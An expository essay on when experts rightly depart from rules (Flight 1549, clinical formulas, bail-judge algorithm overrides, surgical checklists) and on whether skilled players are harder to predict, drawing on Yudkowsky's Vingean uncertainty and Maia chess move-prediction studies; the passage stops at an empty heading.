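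Starting the power unit was the eleventh step on that checklist, and the crew had time to reach only the ninth before they landed on the Hudson River. By starting it early, Sullenberger kept the electrical supply going and the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects the plane against stalling. All 155 people on board survived.

Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its planes spend most of their time. One step required a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the plane never exceeded 214 knots after the collision. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them because he could not know how badly the geese had damaged them. The instructions for landing on water came later in the checklist, and the crew never got to them.

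Sullenberger's departure from procedure was modest. He carried out a listed step out of order, then called for the checklist anyway, which the NTSB judged to be correct under the airline's procedures. Simulator tests also support his decision not to turn back. Pilots who immediately turned towards an airport landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts, but the one pilot who waited 35 seconds, a more realistic time for working out what had happened, failed to land safely.

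He did less well at controlling his speed. He said afterwards that he had stayed safely above the lowest speed that leaves a margin against stalling, but the recorder showed that he was 15 to 19 knots below it for the last 200 feet. Even an expert who performs superbly overall can be wrong about what he has just done. The plane hit the water descending more than three times as fast as the certification rules assumed. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload.

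A justified departure can become part of the next set of rules. The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for double engine failures at low altitude, and exit points in long checklists, such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the plane is below 3,000 feet. But every addition makes a checklist longer. When fire broke out on Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, the crew's checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and the plane crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire. Revisions can also introduce gaps. In 2005 Airbus merged its instructions for landing on water into the engine-failure checklist, but left out the step for switching off the ground-proximity alerts. These alerts sounded repeatedly on Flight 1549, and the plane's automatic low-speed warning could not sound at the same time.

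Work-to-rule protests, in which employees do exactly what the rule book requires, show that many organisations depend on people bending rules every day. In 1968 American air traffic controllers kept strictly to the official spacing between planes, and long delays followed. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes Paris taxi drivers who bring traffic to a standstill by obeying every article of the highway code. It is less clear that all this bending is wise. Protesters choose the slowest reading of each rule, and the harm they cause is immediate and obvious. Controllers who normally let planes fly closer together save time every day, but the reduced safety might show up only in a rare accident.

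### Formulas against clinicians

Meehl became famous for evidence against expert judgement. In a 1954 book he reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success and whether patients would relapse or become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

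William Grove and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2000, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. They covered 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinician did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Formulas outperformed clinicians by some of the widest margins in predicting college grades, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays, and in diagnosing throat infections.

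Clinicians in these studies could have spotted broken legs that the formula left out, and sometimes they must have, but the gains were too small to make up for their errors elsewhere. A major weakness of human judges is that they often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, which is why even a statistical model of a judge tends to beat the judge. A formula gives weak evidence the same weight every time. Kahneman and Klein stress that the formulas were often wrong too, and that the research has not produced clear cases of clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. The results show that people do worse than formulas when the available cues are weak, but they don't show that clinicians are incompetent.

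Most of these studies compared a clinician's own forecast with a formula's, and did not test whether an expert does better by starting from the formula and departing from it only occasionally. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded from the available research that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, and reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones.

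*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is a large-scale study of overrides by judges who decide which defendants to release before trial in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, the judges should release most people and consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A program gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention, and the judges frequently override it.

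A judge may override the program just because she is more lenient than it is. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge's results with what the program would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar groups of people. The researchers could therefore use the results of more lenient judges to estimate what the defendants detained by stricter ones would have done.

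On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better judges had no more years of experience than the others, and they overrode the program about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the program did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed serious violence while on release, a vivid event that gave them no information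 about the next defendant. The study is strong evidence that some people can override rules skillfully, and that experience and authority are poor guides to who they are.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often override job tests end up with worse employees. Most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, aren't justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other people do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

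### Checklists in the operating theatre

A checklist is a milder kind of rule than a risk score, because it mostly reminds experts of steps they already agree with. The best-known test was a 2009 study by Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item surgical checklist, which included confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The researchers followed 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

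In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported on 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists under a government policy. They compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted its checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

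Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that did not introduce the checklist. The 2009 hospitals had volunteered, received help in introducing the checklist and started with more complications, so they had more to gain. In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90 per cent of operations, but staff can tick a box without checking anything. Together, the results suggest that a checklist helps when a team is missing steps and takes the checks seriously, and that ordering people to use one may achieve little.

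Experts who skip checklists are not necessarily showing skill. Kochan, Jensen and colleagues (1997), in *A New Approach to Aeronautical Decision-Making*, describe a 1953 review of pilots who had accidents after deliberately skipping their checklists. The pilots had long histories of not conforming, and some were below average in every measurable respect. Because the review covered only pilots who had accidents, it could not show how many good pilots skipped checklists without harm.

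### Emergencies that arrive unannounced

People have to recognise which emergency they are in before they can follow or break the rule for it. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised, but that the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met in training.

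*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* reports that pilots took longer to respond to an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off when the event surprised them. They knew the procedures, so their difficulty was in recognising that one applied. In the Dreyfuses' terms, they had learned the rules but not all the aspects.

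In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) ran a more controlled experiment than Casner's team and checked how surprised the pilots were, which Casner's team had not done. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, then each faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Before the surprise stall, the researchers told the pilots to climb and pay attention to any illusion of tilting, then asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale near the throttle just as the stall began. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had practised it in the same session. Looking away from the instruments may have caused part of the difference, so the experiment could not separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction.

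These results count against the idea that experts can reliably improvise when their training does not fit. So does a NASA review of voluntary pilot reports, cited by the NTSB. Crews handled more than 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7 per cent of the others. Emergencies without a checklist are probably harder as well as less familiar, and pilots choose what to report, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to checklists. But a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the view that rules mainly hold experts back.

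Casner recommended varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. His results support the Dreyfus brothers' advice to the Air Force to go beyond Boldface and train pilots on many realistic scenarios.

### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he understood each one, but results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuitions usually worked, such as the fire commanders.

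They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where good bets reliably improve a player's prospects even though any one of them may lose.

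| People and task | Valid cues | Practice with feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal nurses spotting infection | Yes | Many sick babies, and test results soon afterwards | Often ahead of the blood test |
| Pilots in a drilled emergency | Yes | Repeated simulator practice | All 18 responded correctly |
| Pilots in the same emergency, unexpected | Yes | Little practice at recognising it | Frequent struggles and critical errors |
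| Bail judges overriding a program | Weak | No way to learn what detained defendants would have done | 90 per cent did worse than the program |
| Experts making long-term political forecasts | Almost none | Answers arrive years later, if at all | No better than newspaper readers |

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

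An expert's confidence is not one of the conditions. Kahneman and Klein think people cannot tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from real skill, so the psychiatric nurse's certainty adds little to the case for her judgement. They also note that people can be expert in one part of their job and not in another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. The conditions therefore have to be applied to each task separately.

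Captain Sullenberger of US Airways Flight 1549 had 19,663 hours of flying experience, which gave him plenty of practice and feedback in judging a plane's height, speed and position. But the airline trained its pilots for double engine failure only at 25,000 feet, in scenarios where at least one engine always restarted. He therefore had good reason to trust his judgement that he could not reach a runway, but much less practice at controlling the plane's speed while descending to a water landing without engine power.

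The conditions are hardest to meet for the rare exceptions that most justify breaking a rule, because nobody gets thousands of hours of practice with events that happen once in a career. Experts may still notice that something is wrong, because they have learned from years of normal cases what normal looks like. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability to spot anomalies as a mark of real expertise. But experts may have to reason out what an anomaly means. Meehl's sociologist can do this without having seen other professors with broken legs, because he knows how legs work. This suggests that experts should trust their intuition more as a signal to stop and look than as a prediction of what will happen. The four small studies of pilots by Kochan and colleagues are consistent with this. In the last, which compared six pilots, those who handled a difficult flight best asked for more good information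 and asked earlier.

### What rules do for other people

Rules also help people work together, so an expert who is right to break one can still cause trouble for colleagues who expected the expert to follow it. Wagner Dodge was right that the burned grass at Mann Gulch would be safe, but he could not get his crew to join him there.

Sullenberger and Skiles were on their first series of flights together, and Skiles had only 37 hours in that type of plane. They coordinated well because the airline had taught them the same division of labour, with one pilot flying while the other works through the checklist. Skiles already had the checklist out when Sullenberger asked for it. Sullenberger also said aloud what he was doing, including when he took over the controls and when he started the power unit early, so Skiles could follow his actions even when he departed from the usual order.

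Rules also let outsiders hold experts to account. A patient or a court can much more easily check whether a surgical team counted the sponges than whether the surgeon's judgement was sound. But people who expect to be blamed may follow a rule to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on official advice expects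 less criticism if it goes wrong.

Finally, rules help people anticipate each other. A red light is useful because drivers who have never met can count on each other to stop. Every exception weakens that benefit, even when a driver correctly sees that the junction is empty and running the light would be safe. Colleagues who have worked together for years may learn to anticipate each other's departures from the rules too. But airlines and hospitals often put together people who barely know each other and have to rely mostly on shared procedure.

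## Why a better player is hard to anticipate

A shared procedure makes colleagues easier to anticipate, but only for people who know it. Predictability is how well a particular observer can say in advance what a performer will do, so the same performer can be easy for one observer to predict and hard for another. The two main arguments that experts are harder to predict than novices come from the Dreyfus brothers' account of skill and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI.

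### What an observer needs to know

Stuart Dreyfus writes that beginners act on rules "just like a computer following a program". A beginner at chess learns to make every exchange that wins material and, when no such exchange is available, to seek control of the centre. The teacher defines the centre squares and gives a rule for calculating how much control a player has. An observer who knows these rules can work out from the board what the beginner will be aiming for in almost any position.

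Nobody has a list like this for the expert, but the Dreyfus brothers did not think that experts act at random. In their 1980 report, they wrote that each situation "immediately dictates" an action to the expert, so anyone who saw the situation the same way ought to be able to predict the action. A beginner watching a master sees the same pieces but not the aspects, such as a weakness on the king's side.

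The Dreyfus brothers held that a performer who meets the same position twice with different goals is in effect facing two different situations. A player who is attacking and a player who is heading for an endgame may therefore choose different moves on identical boards. An observer has to know the player's plan to anticipate the move, so even a fellow expert may guess wrong.

The Danish social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg drew a stronger conclusion from the Dreyfus model. In a passage quoted in *Anmeldelse af Flyvbjerg*, a review of his book, he argues that a predictive theory of human activity has to leave out the context of that activity, and that "this very exclusion of context makes explanation and prediction impossible". This goes too far, because Meehl's formulas left out most of the context and still predicted what patients and students would do at least as well as clinicians could. Flyvbjerg's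 reasoning is more convincing as an argument against the narrower goal of predicting each of an expert's actions from context-free features.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky made his argument in two blog posts of October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. If a weak player could foresee every move that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make, he could play as well as Kasparov by making the move Kasparov would choose in each position. Since the weak player can't play that well, he can't foresee every move, but he can foresee that he will lose.

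Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not good enough to compete for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he can only look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of the result. Elo ratings likewise predict only results.

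Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes how an observer who thinks a performer is more intelligent becomes less confident about the performer's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The term refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

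Predicting an outcome takes some knowledge, though not of the steps. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure that the car will reach the airport. For that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they started.

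A reader of the post objected that there was nothing strange about this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison shows that an outcome can be predictable without much intelligence behind it. But the thermostat's owner lacks only information, and could easily predict the switching with a thermometer. A chess player can see the whole board and still fail to foresee a better player's move, because he lacks the skill to judge the position.

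### A machine that plays the observer's own forecast

An unpredictable opponent is not necessarily strong. Yudkowsky imagines an observer who estimates, in every position, how likely Kasparov is to play each legal move, and a machine that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer is exactly as unsure of the machine's next move as of Kasparov's, but the machine plays far worse.

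Suppose, for example, that the observer always narrows Kasparov's move to three candidates and gives them probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If these estimates are accurate over many games, Kasparov plays the favourite half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The machine plays them at the same rates. But Kasparov rejects the favourite when another move is better, whereas the machine does so by chance, even in positions where the other move loses a piece.

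A surprising move should therefore shift the observer's expectations in opposite directions, depending on which opponent makes it. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, its search has probably found a strength in the move that the observer missed, so the observer should expect to do worse than before. An unlikely move from the random machine is probably just bad, so the observer should expect to do better. The crew at Mann Gulch had to make a similar judgement about Wagner Dodge's fire, and they took it for a mistake.

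Another reader of the 2008 posts compared Kasparov with a pinball, whose path is hard to predict although it always ends up at the bottom of the machine. Someone else replied that if we know how likely the ball is to bounce each way at each point, we can calculate that it will reach the bottom. But a player who chose moves according to the observer's estimates of Kasparov's moves would be much weaker than Kasparov. The observer expects to lose because he also knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

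### Measuring surprise

Information theory can be used to measure how badly an observer's forecast did. If the observer gives an act a probability of q and the performer then does it, the surprise is log₂(1/q) bits. The surprise is 1 bit for an act rated at 50 per cent, 2 bits for one rated at 25 per cent, and 4.3 bits for one rated at 5 per cent.

Suppose that the performer does act i with probability pᵢ, and the observer gives it probability qᵢ. The average surprise is then

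Σ pᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The term H(p) is the entropy, Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ). It measures the average surprise that the performer's own randomness would cause even an observer who knew the true probabilities. The term KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ). It measures the average extra surprise that comes from the observer using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the observer's probabilities match the performer's.

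If a novice follows a known rule nine times in ten and otherwise makes one other known move, a well-informed observer's average surprise is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(10), or about 0.47 bits. The table compares this novice with an expert who always plays the same move in the position. It also includes an observer who has no idea what the novice will do and gives each of the 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent.

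| Performer | Observer | Performer's randomness (bits) | Observer's error (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Knows the rule and how often the novice departs from it | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Novice | Rates all 20 legal moves at 5 per cent | 0.47 | 3.85 | 4.32 |
| Expert | Rates the expert's move at 5 per cent | 0 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Expert | Rates the expert's move at 90 per cent | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

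The expert is less random than the novice, but an observer who gives the expert's move a 5 per cent chance is about nine times as surprised by it as someone who knows the novice's rule is by the novice's move. An observer who gives the expert's move a 90 per cent chance can predict the expert better than anyone can predict the novice. An observer who knows nothing about either player is equally surprised by both, so the novice is easier to predict only for those who know the rule.

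The formula also separates Kasparov from the random machine. With estimates of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the observer's surprise averages 1.5 bits per move against either opponent. Against the machine, all of this surprise comes from the machine's randomness, and study cannot reduce it. If Kasparov would always choose the same move in a given position, all of the surprise he causes comes from the observer's error, and the observer can reduce it by learning more about chess.

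Some experts randomize their choices on purpose. If a tennis player picks one of two corners at random for each serve, with equal probability, any observer's log loss will average at least 1 bit per serve, however much tennis they know.

### What the argument proves

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to observers who are weaker than the performer, and only to predicting every move. Suppose an observer predicts 95 per cent of a champion's moves. The chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the observer played the moves he predicted, he would differ from the champion about twice a game, and two bad moves are often enough to lose. He could therefore predict the champion very well and still be a much weaker player.

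An observer can also be stronger than the player, at least with a computer's help. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan built a model that gives a probability to every legal chess move, using the values that strong programs assign to the moves and a profile of the player's skill (*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics*, 2017). An expanded version fitted the games much more closely but gave almost no probability to some moves that people had played. Such overconfidence can greatly increase the model's prediction error, since a move rated at one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error when a player makes it.

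Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the claim to predictions made "without machine aid" in domains too complicated for perfect play. One reader objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its calculations on paper. This is true, but the person would then be playing as well as Deep Blue, only far too slowly to be useful. So the argument limits what an observer can predict with the time and computing power available, but does not show that a better player's moves are unknowable.

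Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the argument into a formal proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition, so nobody can predict them all.

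Yampolskiy's proof rules out very little. He allows that people may predict a smarter system better than chance. The journal version of his paper, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), is subtitled "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", and the proof depends on the word "All". Predicting only the system's chess moves, or nine-tenths of its decisions, would not make a person as smart as the system, so the proof does not rule out either.

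Yampolskiy also suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the performer. This isn't true in general, since the random machine is weaker than Kasparov and just as surprising. He quotes another Arbital passage on how an AI that is less competent than people overall may still be unpredictable, because it searches among strategies they find hard to consider. Surprising moves are therefore poor evidence of skill unless the player also wins.

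A performer can also be more predictable in some activities than in others. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't tip the board over. Vinge claimed that the world would pass beyond our understanding once intelligences greater than our own existed. Among the replies that Yampolskiy collects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we could predict a good deal about that world if we knew what its most powerful agents valued, while Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities. Like Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov, these predictions concern outcomes or limits rather than individual actions.

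### When the novice is harder to predict

In many positions the expert is the easier player to predict, even for a weak observer. Suppose the opponent has just captured a player's queen and recapturing is the only good reply. An expert might recapture 99 per cent of the time. A beginner might do so 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise overlook it and choose evenly among ten other moves. An observer who knew these percentages exactly would have about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the expert's move and 1.9 about the beginner's. Strong players agree here because the position leaves them no reasonable alternative. The same happens throughout a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where an ordinary adult who knows perfect play can usually rule out most of an expert's options.

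The Dreyfus argument also depends on the novice having been taught a rule. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say in their 1980 report that a person can pick up a skill "like a baby", by imitation and "floundering trial-and-error". They say their model describes only learning from an instructor or a manual. Even instructed beginners depart from their rules and, as the tennis server's tosses show, often fail to do what they intend.

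An untaught beginner has no rule that an observer could learn. If he copies a parent's moves, someone who has watched the parent may be able to predict him. But if he knows only how the pieces move and picks one of 20 legal moves at random, his move will surprise any observer by at least 4.3 bits on average. That is as surprising as the expert's move in the table is to someone who gave it a 5 per cent chance, but no knowledge of chess will make the beginner's move easier to predict.

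## How predictable novices and experts are when measured

Invented percentages can make either novices or experts look easier to predict, so comparing them requires real data. Chess provides the most. The website Lichess publishes every rated game played on it, with the players' ratings and clock times, and since 2020 several teams have trained neural networks on these records to predict players' next moves. Researchers have gathered less evidence on tennis serves, penalty kicks, cockpit scanning and clinical diagnosis.

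### Scoring a forecast

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's first guess is the move the human played. It is easy to understand, but it is crude because a correct guess made with 34 per cent confidence counts as much as one made with 99 per cent.

Perplexity accounts for the predictor's confidence. Researchers average the surprise, in bits, over all the moves played, then raise 2 to that power. Suppose a predictor gave a probability of 50 per cent to one move played and 12.5 per cent to the next. The surprises are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the predictor was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely moves. A lower perplexity means the players were easier to predict, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

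No forecaster can expect to predict human chess players perfectly, because, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2*, even the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position.

### Maia, Stockfish and Maia-2

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the first ten plies of every game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

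The network trained on the weakest players correctly predicted at most 50.8 per cent of moves, and the one trained on the strongest at most 52.9 per cent. Each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. The 1900 network predicted only 46 per cent of the moves of 1100-rated players, so weak players have their own patterns, which a network can learn only from their games.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested how often people played the move that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, considered best. Stockfish matched at most 41.1 per cent of their moves. Its match rate was about five percentage points higher for 1900-rated players than for 1100-rated ones. Versions that searched less deeply, and so played worse, also matched stronger players more often. Like Yudkowsky trying to guess Kasparov's move, an observer who relies on Stockfish can only name the best move.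 Better players are easier to predict this way because they find that move more often.

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account.

| Lichess rating | Move-matching accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.7% | 4.30 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 54.2% | 3.90 |
| Above 2000 | 53.9% | 4.02 |

Tang and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity on different sets of positions. By both measures, the two stronger groups were slightly easier to predict than the weakest, and the middle group was the easiest. Average surprise was 2.10 bits for the weakest group, 1.96 for the middle one and 2.01 for the strongest.

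The top group is also less expert than its label, "Master", implies. About one Lichess player in ten has a rating above 2000, and most of them are strong amateurs, whom Stuart Dreyfus would probably class as competent or proficient. These figures are therefore weak evidence about grandmasters, his example of experts.

### Stronger predictors

Later networks predict people better, mostly because they use more information. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which treats the moves of a game like the words of a sentence. It matched 55.7 per cent of players' moves in blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Maia matched 51.6 per cent of them. Allie's predictions of how long a player would think correlated at 0.70 with the actual times, and it resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where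 the human did.

*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) gave a network the previous 20 moves and the time left on the clock, and tested it on 100,000 positions from each of 11 rating bands. The network correctly predicted 49.5 per cent of moves by players rated below 1100, 53.5 per cent for those rated 1100 to 1199, 57.4 per cent for those rated 1900 to 1999, and 56.8 per cent for those rated 2000 or above. The largest difference between adjacent bands was between the two lowest, so the players closest to being real beginners were clearly the hardest to predict.

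The most accurate general predictor of human moves is Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026). It matched 57.1 per cent of the moves in Allie's test. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) compared Maia-2 with a small and a large version of Maia-3 on the same moves, taken from slower games in which each player had about ten minutes or more.

| Lichess rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, small | Maia-3, large |
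|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

Players rated 2500 to 2800 were only 3.3 points easier to predict than players rated 900 to 1200 with Maia-2, but 9.1 points easier with the large Maia-3. Maia-3 improved prediction a little for novices and a great deal for experts. The comparison is slightly uneven because Maia-2 was trained on slower games like these and Maia-3 on blitz, but that should have favoured Maia-2.

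Monroe and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting average surprise into two parts, the player's randomness and the observer's error. They describe weak play as simple but inconsistent, so a modest network soon learns its regularities and the remaining surprise is mostly randomness. Strong play is more consistent but takes more understanding of chess to predict, so much of the surprise comes from the observer's error, which better networks can remove. In their tests, enlarging the network improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

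This reading is plausible, but nobody can measure a player's true randomness directly, because the same person rarely faces the same position enough times. Some of what looks like randomness in weak players may be personal habit. Carlson fitted a short description of each player's style from that player's earlier moves. Using this description reduced average surprise by 0.28 per cent for players rated 2250 to 2500, and by 1.39 per cent for those rated 1000 to 1250. Both gains are small, but knowing the individual evidently helps more in predicting a weak player than a strong one.

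### The very best players

Predictions got worse again above 2800. The best players may be more varied, as the Dreyfus brothers' account might suggest, or the networks may have had too little suitable training. Monroe and colleagues gave all games above 2600 the same training weight as a single 100-point band lower down, so Maia-3 was trained on relatively little elite play. They leave open whether the highest achievable accuracy keeps rising with skill or falls above 2600.

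The data at this level also need cleaning. Carlson found that computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, mostly for cheating, supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of the moves in the raw samples from players above 3000. Removing them left 105 human players in that band for the test. He then took Maia-3's 16 likeliest moves in each position, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. Accuracy rose from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent, including a small gain from the style descriptions. Part of the improvement came from slower games, which Maia-3 had not seen in training, but in blitz alone accuracy still rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.

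With this help, the strongest humans became the most predictable group in Carlson's tests. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3 favoured a tactical mistake and the human found the best move. Players above 3000 avoided such mistakes 83 per cent of the time. Maia-3 does not search ahead, so its failure to predict these moves suggests that elite players calculate even in fast games. Carlson got a similar result in the board game Go, where adding search improved predictions of professionals by about 2 per cent and made almost no difference for amateurs.

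A predictor that is right 68 per cent of the time is still far from predicting a whole game, so the measurements are consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. But they count against the looser idea that skill makes individual moves harder to predict, at least for a powerful program.

### Weaker observers and taught rules

A weak predictor can do poorly on experts as well as novices. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, used a simple language model that takes only the last four moves as input and has no representation of the board or the rules of chess. Its accuracy was lowest in the middle of the game, and they traced much of the drop to players rated up to 1000 and players rated 2250 or more. They suggest that novices play almost at random at this stage, while experts leave the common patterns for more sophisticated plans. Both explanations are guesses, but the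 second fits the finding that experts become easier to predict when the predictor has more knowledge of chess.

None of these studies recorded what the players had been taught, so none tests the Dreyfus brothers' claim about novices in its original form. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers took opening advice from chess textbooks, such as controlling the centre, developing pieces quickly, castling early and not moving the queen too soon. A program tracked how far each player followed each piece of advice, and a conventional machine-learning model used this record, rather than the full board, to predict the next move. They report predictions 25 per cent better than Maia's, using far less computing.

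This is evidence that knowing a textbook's rules helps an observer predict the moves of people who have probably read one. It covers only intermediate players in the opening, and the training data was an artificially balanced mix of moves that people played and moves they could have played, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary games. A direct test would compare beginners with experts and give the observer the beginners' actual lessons.

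### Openings

The Maia and Allie tests left out the start of each game because players can memorise it. The opening is a hard part of the game to predict, even though masters know many opening moves by heart, as Chassy and Gobet found. Tarun Kumar S kept it in and found that his network matched 52.1 per cent of moves in the first ten plies, compared with 55.8 per cent in the middlegame and 62.5 per cent in the endgame.

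This is probably because there are many respectable ways to start a game, and a player who has memorised several can choose any of them. Predicting the choice depends more on knowing the player than on knowing chess. In Carlson's tests, descriptions of individual style helped most in the first ten plies. An opponent who has studied a master's earlier games can therefore probably predict the master's opening moves much better than a stranger can.

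### Predicting mistakes

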